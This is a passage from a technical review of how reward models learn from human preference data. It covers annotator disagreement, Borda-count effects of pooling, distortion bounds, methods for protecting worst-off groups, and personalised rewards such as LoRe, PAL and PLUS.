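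These benchmarks have one preferred response per pair, so they test whether a reward model predicts the winner and how confident it is, but not whether it predicts how a group would split. *Diverging Preferences* tested this and found that the gap between the two responses' scores was similar whether annotators disagreed or agreed, even when reward models were trained on every annotator's label. Fang and colleagues, however, found smaller gaps with soft labels than with majority labels. Both findings can hold because a reward model can become less confident in general without learning which new pairs people will dispute.

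### Separating a response's quality from disagreement about it

With one score per response, a Bradley-Terry model can represent a 6–4 split only by placing the two scores close together. But the split could also mean that people disagree strongly about one of the responses. A Gaussian reward model represents this by giving each response a mean score r and a standard deviation s, which describes how widely its value varies. The probability that A beats B is then

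Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability under the normal distribution. A 60% preference for A could come from a difference in means of 0.25 and a combined standard deviation of 1, or from a difference of 2.5 and a combined standard deviation of 10. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number never changes the predicted choices.

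Fang and colleagues resolved this ambiguity by adding two fixed thresholds, called anchors, and labelling each response by whether it exceeds them, in effect as "bad", "normal" or "good". The probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds always determine a response's mean and standard deviation. For example, if the thresholds are −1 and +1, a response with an 84% chance of exceeding the lower one and a 16% chance of exceeding the upper one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

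On MultiPref, the largest model with anchors from an existing reward model scored 82.9% on RewardBench. The Gaussian model without anchors scored 78.3%, and the Bradley-Terry model with soft labels scored 72.6%. On PPE-P the three scores were much closer, at 61.3%, 60.9% and 60.4% in the same order.

The reward model that supplied the anchor labels scored 93.1% on RewardBench, and the simpler models received no such labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from imitating a stronger model rather than from separating quality and disagreement. The anchor labels also came from a single score for each response, so they had no direct information about how people disagreed.

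Fang and colleagues also trained policies and scored them with a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. Policies trained against the majority-label model and the Gaussian model without anchors soon deteriorated, while policies trained with anchors did not. Favouring responses with a low standard deviation also improved results when the team used reward models to choose the best of several responses.

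### Recovering the strength of preferences

The share of votes doesn't reliably show how strongly people feel. Ten people may all prefer the version of an answer without a typo, even if none of them cares much. If six people strongly prefer one political answer and four strongly prefer another, the vote is close although all ten feel strongly. A Bradley-Terry model would produce a large score gap in the first case and a small one in the second.

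ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues developed for response times, can use any signal that puts comparisons in order of strength. It sorts a group of comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds an imaginary comparison with a score gap of zero at the end. Training then looks for score gaps that make this order likely. Suppose the reward model gives the winners of two comparisons leads of 2 and 1 points. The probability of ranking the comparison with the 2-point lead first, the other second and the imaginary one last is

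e² / (e² + e¹ + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + 1) ≈ 0.49

Swapping the first two gives only 0.22, so the loss is lower when the stronger preference has the larger gap. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, which has four people's judgments of each pair, and averaged the results over 30 training runs. Ranking comparisons by how many annotators agreed raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. It also matched the Bradley-Terry model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using annotators' statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" added 0.6 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.41). Response times did poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair.

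Even random rankings improved accuracy on MultiPref's own test data, so some of the benefit there came from the training method rather than from information about strength. Random rankings did not help on RewardBench 2, which makes the gain from agreement more convincing. Stated strength had helped more in HelpSteer2-Preference, possibly because Wang and colleagues averaged three people's answers on a finer scale, while Kaufmann and colleagues used one person's choice between two levels.

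### Is disagreement noise or information?

Developers who filter out disputed pairs usually treat disagreement as noise. In 2023, Gooding and Mansoor tested this approach on the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' study. Annotators split 11–11 on one pair, and all 22 chose the same summary on another. The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, pairs across a range of agreement levels, and a random sample.

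The reward model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was the least accurate. Experts had separately rated a set of news summaries. The mixed-agreement model's scores tracked their relevance ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.51 for the model trained on the highest agreement. For factual consistency, the highest-agreement model did better, with a correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.35. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people agree most easily when the difference between two summaries is obvious, so a model trained on unanimous pairs may learn mostly superficial differences. The study covered a single task, and its mixed and random sets were similar, so it offers only limited support for keeping disputed pairs.

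Disputed pairs can be useful for training even if we don't know why people disagreed. Suppose 60% of annotators choose A. Perhaps everyone is unsure and picks A 60% of the time, or 60% of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. In both cases, two different people agree 52% of the time. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because unsure annotators would repeat their choice only 52% of the time, while annotators with firm preferences would repeat it every time.

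*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should make such checks before deciding how to merge answers. It draws on survey research from the 1960s, in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. Other people form a preference on the spot, depending on the wording. For example, "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" can lead to different choices even though they mean the same thing.

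When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from human feedback data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Inconsistent annotators can therefore have a large effect on merged labels. But a smaller group's majority also changes more easily by chance, so we can't assume that every changed verdict corrected a mistake.

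Annotators can each be perfectly consistent and still interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Having them repeat their judgments would not reveal the misunderstanding, but asking for written reasons might.

When annotators give no written reasons, the words they highlight can give some idea of what they noticed. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied 20,148 social media posts that three people had each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. On posts where annotators disagreed only about whether the content was hateful or offensive, 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels shared more than half of their highlighted words, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. Careless reading is therefore unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.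 Annotators may have different thresholds for calling something hateful, although they could also have misunderstood the labels.

Annotator identities can show whether someone's choices follow a pattern across many posts. Muhumuza and colleagues used identities to train a classifier with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. Averaging these outputs reduced the classifier's confidence when it was wrong about disputed hateful or offensive posts, from 0.71 with majority labels to 0.50, but its accuracy on all disputed posts also fell, from 57.9% to 54.5%. The averaging may have discarded some of what the separate outputs had learned, and the test counted the majority label as correct. The result concerns classification rather than reward models, but it shows that keeping identities during training may achieve little if the predictions are merged afterwards.

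The right way to handle disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. Collecting more votes can reduce random errors, and clearer instructions can help when annotators interpret a question differently. If people hold firm but opposing preferences, more votes only give a more precise measure of the split, and developers still have to decide whose preferences the reward should follow.

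## Pooling people who disagree into one reward

Most reward models give each response one score for everyone. When people disagree, fitting that score to their pooled choices determines how much each person's preferences count, even if no developer chose a rule for this. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of winning against the other responses. The name comes from an election method in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it.

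### Why pooled training follows the Borda count

Let p(a,c) be the share of pooled choices that favour response a over response c. Suppose the developer collects equally many comparisons of every pair, has unlimited data and lets each response have its own score. The best Bradley-Terry fit then makes each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins, as with the win counts described earlier:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a,c), summed over the rivals c

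The right side is a's Borda count multiplied by the number of rivals. If a had a higher Borda count than b but no higher score, the model would predict that a does no better than b against any third response and wins at most half its comparisons with b. Response a would then have no more predicted wins than b despite having more actual wins, so these scores cannot be the best fit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average value rank responses in the same order if people differ only by random noise, meaning that their deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide people more than others. In one of their examples, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average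 value (6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C) and wins 60% of comparisons with each rival. But B wins 40% of comparisons with A and 90% with C, an average of 65%, so the reward model ranks B first. This happens even though everyone chooses the response they prefer, whereas the similar reversal in Xing's work came from inattentive annotators.

This also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who likes A best could claim to prefer C to B, which lowers B's average without affecting A's. If slightly more than 10% of people did so, A would overtake B.

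When some responses appear in more comparisons than others, they count for more in the average. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much political groups valued each answer from how often group members gave it, then simulated pairwise comparisons between answers. For 306 questions (20%), changing how often each answer appeared could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top answer. For half of the 306, moving 23% of the appearances from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. The ranking by average value does not depend on how often answers appear.

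### How pooling loses the strength of preferences

Suppose 55% of people gain 1 unit of value from getting A instead of B, and 45% lose 10 units. The average effect of choosing A is

0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 10 = −3.95

If 55% of people prefer response A to response B, and everyone picks the response they prefer, the reward model scores A log(55/45), or about 0.20, above B. The scores would be the same even if getting A instead of B left the minority 1,000 units worse off.

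Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all customers' pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts students who need the money. Maximising average value instead would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences. It would also require a way to compare how much different people value an outcome.

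Noisy choices can carry some information about intensity, because people with little at stake choose against their own preference more often. Suppose each person in the 55–45 example follows a Bradley-Terry model, with the gains and losses as score gaps. People in the majority then choose A only 73% of the time, and people in the minority almost never do. A wins about 40% of all comparisons, so the pooled reward now favours B.

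But noise doesn't always solve the problem. If 68% of people gain 1 unit from A and 32% lose 10, A wins half of the comparisons, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. The average effect is about −2.5 in the first case and zero in the second.

### How pooling loses the pattern of disagreement

Suppose half of the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. B is everyone's second choice, but every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent and chose at random. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank the responses B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, which makes A everyone's second choice. A developer looking for a compromise could not tell from the pooled comparisons which response to pick, or whether people had preferences at all.

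Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar example to prove that, among rules that award points by rank, Borda count is essentially the only one that can work from pooled pairwise shares. Pooling removes the information required to count first choices, for instance.

Two answers from the same person are enough to separate these cases. Suppose the developer asks each person to choose between A and B, and then between B and C. The table shows how often people would give each combination of answers.

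| Population | A, then B | A, then C | B, then B | B, then C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rank A, B, C; half rank C, B, A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Half rank B, A, C; half rank C, A, B | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In every population, half of the people choose A in the first question and half choose B in the second, so we can't distinguish the populations by looking at each question separately. We have to link each person's answers to the two questions. Even a few linked answers help a lot, because the chance that ten indifferent people would all fit the first row's pattern is only 1 in 1,024.

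The developer loses the information by discarding the link between one person's answers. A random code shared by the two answers would keep that link without recording names, or the developer could ask each person to rank all three responses at once. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a related argument by Chidambaram and colleagues, who propose ternary feedback because pairwise labels alone can fail to separate groups with different preferences.

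Letting people declare a tie would help less, because it would identify the indifferent population but not distinguish the other two. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies this ambiguity, in which observed disagreement may reflect lasting differences between people, a lack of preference that a forced choice hides, or both.

### Recovering the average from linked answers

Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of these impossibility results. If there are at least two responses and two types of people, no method can always learn from anonymous comparisons how the responses rank by average reward. This holds for any continuous rule relating the gap between two responses' rewards to the chance that a person chooses one over the other.

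Linking each person's answers makes an approximate correction possible. In the earlier example, 68% of people gain 1 unit from A and 32% lose 10. If people judged the same pair twice, with independent noise, they would choose A both times 36% of the time, compared with 25% if everyone were indifferent. The excess indicates how much preferences vary between people. Shirali and colleagues use such estimates to correct the loss in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a simulation with three types of people, ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle of a range, although the average reward was highest towards the two sides. The correction moved the policy towards the sides.

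With more information, a developer can recover the average exactly. Suppose there are two equally common types, and their score gaps between A and B are 1 and −3. Ask one person of each type, and keep the result only if they agree. Then

(chance that both choose A) / (chance that both choose B) = e¹ × e⁻³ = e⁻²

The logarithm of this ratio is −2, the sum of the two gaps. Half of that is −1, the average gap. Pooling the choices instead would give a gap of about −0.45. So the cases in which people agree are enough to find their average reward, even when their preferences differ.

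Shirali and colleagues also show that this method cannot avoid wasting data when there are more than three types of annotator. Any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must then discard every pair on which the types disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give the responses. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards would use all the data, but it takes more resources and requires knowing each annotator's type.

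An experiment tested the approach on real prompts and responses with three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on their pooled choices agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on unanimous choices raised this to 93.9%. However, the experiment redrew the simulated choices until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real annotators.

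### How much value can pooling lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much learning the wrong average worsens responses. Its measure, distortion, is the best achievable average value divided by the average value of the trained policy. A distortion of 2 means that people get, on average, half the value they could have had. In their model, each person gives every response a value u between 0 and 1 and chooses a over b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))). Higher β means that people more reliably choose the response they prefer.

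If each person provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. This limit is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.53 for β = 5, even with unlimited data. More reliable choices make the worst case worse because they hide how strongly people feel.

A numerical example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose that β = 5 and about 20% of people value response A at 1 and all other responses at 0. The remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority chooses A over any other response 99% of the time, while the majority chooses A 38% of the time because it values the alternatives only slightly more. Across the whole group, A wins half its comparisons, and so does every other response. A's average value is 0.20 and every other response's is 0.08, but nothing in the anonymous comparisons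 identifies A, so when there are many responses, a guess will almost certainly miss it.

Gölz and colleagues prove that a pooled reward cannot achieve the best possible guarantee. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, its worst-case distortion is above the limit but at most the limit squared, which is 6.4 for β = 5. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy towards the equilibrium of the two-policy game described earlier, and it achieves the limit exactly.

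The difference grows when the policy has to stay close to the starting model. Suppose most comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never produces. The pooled reward then fits those comparisons well at the expense of others, including the comparison between the two responses the policy can realistically produce. The pooled reward's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same.

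Collecting several comparisons from each person doesn't help if the method ignores which comparisons came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that the lower limit still applies to Borda count and Nash learning in that case, though a method that grouped comparisons by person might do better.

These are worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured distortion. Nash learning, which treated everyone alike, had a distortion of 1.28 in the worst-served group. A policy that could respond differently to different groups reduced this to 1.08. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among answers to a difficult question, so the result gives little idea of the losses in language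 models.

### Giving each response a range of scores

Some methods summarize the whole population with more than one score per response. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores. One version is the Gaussian reward model from the previous section, and another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Developers can treat a wide spread as a sign that a response may divide people, or that annotators may have judged it by different criteria.

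Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They combined the two kinds of labels without marking which was which in the reward model's training data. They then checked whether the model scored the safe or the harmful response higher in 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving dangerous help.

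| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten-score version, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-score version, using a low score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The low score in the last row is the 1st percentile of a response's distribution, so a response does well only if almost all its possible scores are good. A dangerous answer can be both very helpful and very harmful, which gives it a high average but a wide spread. Using the average did worse than using a single score, so the improvement came from penalising the spread.

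The hidden disagreement in this experiment was partly artificial. In the original data, reward models could predict from the prompt whether annotators had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human annotators, its labels matched theirs only 63% of the time.

A range of scores also cannot recover every kind of lost disagreement. In the population split evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, a Gaussian model with equal means fits the data perfectly, because it predicts 50% for every pair. It does so however wide the spreads are, so the comparisons cannot determine the spreads.

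### A small set of rewards

Another option is to keep several complete rewards, each with its own ranking of the responses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) looks for a weighted set of rewards that matches how annotators split on each pair, a property it calls pairwise calibration. If 70% of people prefer a to b, rewards with 70% of the total weight should score a above b. The method needs the share of votes for each pair, but not the annotators' identities.

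A small set can come close to this goal. If a developer could copy the preferences of 25 randomly chosen people, the average squared error in the predicted shares would be at most 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of rewards needed grows only in inverse proportion to the squared error a developer will accept. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, even for one prompt with every vote share known. In practice, the researchers train reward models one at a time, each to correct the error left by the earlier ones. The resulting sets matched the annotators' splits better than any single reward that treats every pair as a unanimous vote could. This is a weak comparison, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict split votes.

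A calibrated set of rewards reproduces the splits but may not represent the people who produced them. For the evenly split population, two equally weighted rewards are perfectly calibrated if they rank the responses A, B, C and C, B, A, but also if they rank them B, A, C and C, A, B. If the developer trains a policy on each reward and lets users choose between the policies, the first pair offers A and C, while the second offers B and C. With the second pair, half of the population would lose its favourite response, A, and B, which replaces it, is nobody's favourite.

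Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove rewards that disagree sharply with most people, but their guarantee is weak when disagreement is common. If the best single reward disagrees with a random person on 20% of comparisons, the theorem cannot guarantee a typical error below 25 percentage points after removal.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses several rewards to train one policy. It first estimates a reward for each group with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which group the data came from and refitting each group's reward. It then trains the policy to maximise the lowest group reward.

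Chakraborty and colleagues designed their method because a single reward can leave out a minority's preferences entirely. In an experiment with film reviews, most simulated people cared about positive sentiment, and a minority cared about conciseness. A policy trained on the pooled reward produced very positive text but ignored conciseness. They also prove a lower bound on how much a group loses from pooling. This minimum loss is larger when the group's preferences are more distinctive and smaller when the group makes up more of the population.

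Maximising the lowest group's reward requires comparing rewards between groups, but pairwise choices don't contain the information needed to do that. Suppose the first group values A at 1 and B at 0, and the second values A at 0 and B at 10. The policy that maximises the lower reward gives A 91% of the time, so both groups receive about 0.91. Adding 10 to both of the first group's values doesn't change its choices, but the second group now never receives more than the first, so the best policy always gives B. The same comparisons can therefore lead to either policy, depending on an arbitrary zero point.

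Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the only way to combine groups' rewards without this problem is a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group needs another way to decide which group that is, such as setting each group's average reward for the starting model to zero. The groups may also be wrong. If each person provides only one anonymous comparison, expectation-maximisation is no better than other methods at distinguishing the populations in the earlier table.

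### Should everyone share one reward?

Pooling gives the reward model more data to learn from, because every comparison helps train the same parameters. At the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured, dividing 64,000 comparisons equally among eight reward models would lower each model's accuracy by about 3.3 percentage points, and the models would have to make up that loss by fitting their groups better. A shared reward also gives everyone the same standard, which outsiders can test and criticise, and it doesn't require a profile of each user.

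Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a shared reward serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, training favours directness for everyone. Someone can also be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. Even if most users seem satisfied, Gârbacea notes, they have never tried a version that suits them better, and overall satisfaction can hide a poorly served minority. To keep costs down, a developer can add a small set of personal weights to a shared model, and existing systems can serve thousands of these sets on a single graphics processor.

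Gârbacea argues that factual accuracy and protection against serious harm should stay the same for everyone, while tone, length and level of detail can vary. She places value-laden topics in between and says they need safeguards. Her proposal therefore keeps some of the shared standards that supporters of pooling want, and much of the disagreement is about what should vary between users. This is hard to decide in the Pell Grant example, because information about the grant is factual, but how prominently a chatbot should mention it depends on the student.

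Gârbacea also claims that personalisation can help people with minority preferences without making the service worse for the majority. This is hard to guarantee if personalisation leaves less data for each reward or exposes private information. She herself warns that preferences about style and content can reveal a person's politics, health or finances, and that a system with this knowledge could manipulate that person. She cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models, but a model with information about the user has an obvious advantage on such tasks, so the gains do not show how much people lose from a pooled reward.

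Profiling is less of a concern when a developer links only a few answers from the same annotator. Shirali and colleagues' correction needs only pairs of answers from the same person, and it still produces a single policy for everyone. A developer could therefore recover some of what pooling loses without building a profile of any user.

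## A short profile for each person, as numbers or as text

Linking a few answers from the same annotator helps a developer estimate what people want on average. With more, the developer can try to predict what one person wants and record that prediction in a user profile. A reward model that takes the profile as input can score the same response high for one user and low for another.

### A person's reward as a weighted sum

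Training a separate reward model for every user would take far more comparisons than most people would ever provide. Reward factorisation reduces the number by assuming that people differ only in how much they care about a few shared qualities. The reward model gives each response K scores, φ₁ to φ_K, and each user u has K weights. The user's reward is the weighted sum:

r_u(x,y) = w₁φ₁(x,y) + w₂φ₂(x,y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x,y)

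Suppose the shared scores measure brevity, warmth and use of sources. Response A scores 2, 0 and 1, and response B scores 0, 1 and 2. Lena's weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so her reward is 1.5 for A and 0.4 for B, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that she will choose A 75% of the time. Omar's weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so his reward is 0.9 for A and 1.6 for B, and the model predicts that he will choose A 33% of the time.

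In practice, training adjusts the shared scores and everyone's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and nobody names the scores in advance. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to collaborative ranking, which predicts one person's choices partly from those of people with similar tastes. Collaborative ranking treats preferences as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and assumes that a few underlying patterns can reproduce the whole table. There are far too many possible prompts and responses for such a table, so a neural network computes the shared scores instead.

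For a new user, the developer freezes the shared scores and fits only the weights. With five scores and weights that must add up to one, the developer has four numbers to estimate. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that about ten answers are enough. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies a similar idea to the network's parameters. Each user's changes are the product of a matrix that everyone shares and a smaller matrix specific to that user.

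Ten choices can fit many different sets of weights. If all ten of someone's chosen responses were shorter and friendlier than the rejected ones, the person might care about brevity, friendliness or both. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for storing only a single best guess of each user's weights and for estimating those weights without using patterns found in other users.

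### Placing people between prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each person as a mixture of K prototypes, where K is small. In one version of the method, each prototype is an ideal point in the space of responses, and a user's own ideal is a weighted average of the prototypes. People tend to choose whichever response is closer to their ideal. In the other version, each prototype is a reward function that depends on the prompt, and the user's reward is a weighted sum of these functions. In both versions, a new user adds only K weights.

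The two versions can represent different people. Suppose only length matters, and the prototypes have ideals of 100 and 500 words. In the ideal-point version, a user with equal weights has an ideal of 300 words. In a weighted sum of "shorter is better" and "longer is better", equal weights make the two preferences cancel out, so the user appears not to care about length. But the ideal-point version cannot represent someone who wants 700 words, because no average of 100 and 500 is that high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not generalise to people outside the range of the learned prototypes.

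They tested the second version on Reddit summaries, using a variant of the data in which the labels depend on length. Most simulated users preferred longer summaries, and a minority preferred shorter ones.

| Method | Accuracy for known users | Accuracy for new users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalised DPO | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL, two prototypes | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL used ten comparisons from each new user. The paper reports that it was 36% more accurate for new users, but this is a difference in percentage points, and the relative gain is about 66%. However, the personalised version of DPO treated all new users alike, so it could not learn which of them preferred short summaries. That preference is also easy to learn from ten comparisons. The experiment shows that a few weights can be enough when people differ along a shared direction, but not how often real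 people differ in this way.

On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between generated images, PAL was 70.0% accurate on test pairs, compared with 68.0% for an existing reward model, and neither had been trained on those pairs. But PAL could beat the existing model even with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same reward, so the gain did not depend on personalisation. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to annotators had removed much of the natural variation from datasets like this one. When they added red and blue filters to the images and simulated groups that preferred one colour or the other, PAL reached 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single reward.

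Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on the error for new users in a simplified, linear version of the ideal-point model. One part of the bound shrinks like √(K/m), where m is the number of comparisons from the new user, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The other part depends on how well the model learned the shared structure from earlier users, and it is small only when the number of earlier users is well above the square of the number of features. With 1,000 features, that means more than a million people, ignoring constants.

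### Do personal weights help with real people?

Bose and colleagues' method, LoRe, learns a linear map from 4,096 features of a frozen reward model to the shared scores. They first tested it on simulated users whose preferences were weighted sums of ten existing reward models. In the most diverse simulated population, LoRe was 93.3% accurate for new users, compared with 86.4% for a single reward. The test favoured LoRe because the simulated preferences had exactly the form it assumes.

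The gain was smaller for 40 real annotators of Reddit summaries. With 150 comparisons from each known user and 50 from each new one, LoRe was 66.7% accurate for new users, compared with 64.3% for a single reward. The gain was larger on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries chose between responses from 21 language models. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy there for new users who had supplied fewer than four comparisons each on average, ten percentage points above a single reward.

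That result has not held up. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each preferred response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred response by its punctuation. After they fixed this, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the frozen reward model. In private correspondence, the LoRe team attributed the difference between the published and corrected results to this error. Other results from the same code should be treated with caution until someone reruns them.

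Eldagla and colleagues then tested directly whether personal weights help. They divided each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part:

user's weights = shared weights + personal deviation

Setting every user's deviation from the shared weights to zero shows how much the personal part of the model contributes. In a test on 200 users from Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons per user, the full model was 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the frozen reward model. Removing the personal part changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The personal part did not help even for users with at least 250 comparisons. For new users, fitting a deviation to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with using the shared weights alone. More comparisons closed this gap but never raised accuracy above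 that of the shared weights.

The team tested whether the method could detect personal preferences at all by simulating users with conflicting tastes. Each user's own weights predicted 91% of their choices, compared with 52% for a single shared reward. The team also planted opposite preferences for two groups in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong, consistent differences, though it could still miss weaker ones. The frozen features may also limit it, because training a reward model on pooled choices does little to preserve features on which people's opposing preferences cancel out.

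The experiments also show why negative weights are useful. With one shared score and only positive weights, LoRe did no better than chance on the simulated users, because it could not represent someone who disliked what others liked. Allowing negative weights raised accuracy to 89%. LoRe needed a second score to do equally well.

### Finding a basis that people can read

The scores in a learned basis have no names, so users can't interpret a profile such as (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for a basis made of ordinary words. They started with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena and kept 18,319 with a single exchange in English and a clear winner. They told GPT-4o which response the person had chosen in each conversation and asked it to name the likely reasons.

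This produced 4,469 different preferences, many of them close in meaning. GPT-4o sorted them in batches into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. A conversation could fall into several categories, and the most common were clarity (48% of conversations), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

The 21 categories contained more than 89% of the 4,469 preferences, so a short vocabulary can describe most of GPT-4o's explanations. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe this as covering more than 89% of the variation between individuals, but they did not estimate any individual's preferences. If everyone wanted clear and accurate answers to the same degree, those categories would still cover a large share of the reasons without capturing any difference between people. The figure therefore does not show that 21 weights can describe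 most people.

To check the explanations, the researchers showed 50 people 20 choices each, with six possible reasons for every choice. People could select more than one. They selected GPT-4o's explanation about 70% of the time and "other reasons" 8%. This suggests that the explanations were plausible, although people may accept a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the original choice.

Named categories can still be useful for training. When Vodrahalli and colleagues fine-tuned models on comparisons where conciseness seemed to decide the choice, responses became 60% shorter. Fine-tuning improved performance significantly for nearly 40% of the categories. They leave giving each user a weight for each category to future work.

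A single set of weights may also be too rigid for one person. Humour mattered for questions about the arts and humanities but hardly at all for questions about computer science. Someone who likes jokes in a short story may not want any in a bug report, so the right weight for humour depends on the prompt.

### How PLUS learns to write a profile

A text profile can state such conditions in words. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developed Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. It trains two language models together. One, the summariser, writes the profiles, and the other is a reward model that reads them. Training repeats four steps:

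1. The summariser reads a few of a user's past conversations, usually with the chosen and rejected responses, and writes a profile of at most 50 or 100 words.
2. The reward model reads the profile, a new prompt and two responses, and scores each response. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference into a probability.
3. The summariser receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability assigned to the response the user really chose. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes profiles that earn high rewards more likely.
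4. The reward model trains on the same choices, using the new profiles.

Suppose a profile leads the reward model to give the user's actual choice an 80% chance. The summariser's reward is then log 0.8, or −0.22. With a profile too vague to help, the chance would stay at 50% and the reward would be −0.69. A misleading profile that lowered the chance to 20% would reduce the reward to −1.61. The summariser therefore learns to include whatever helps predict choices, without anyone specifying what a good profile looks like.

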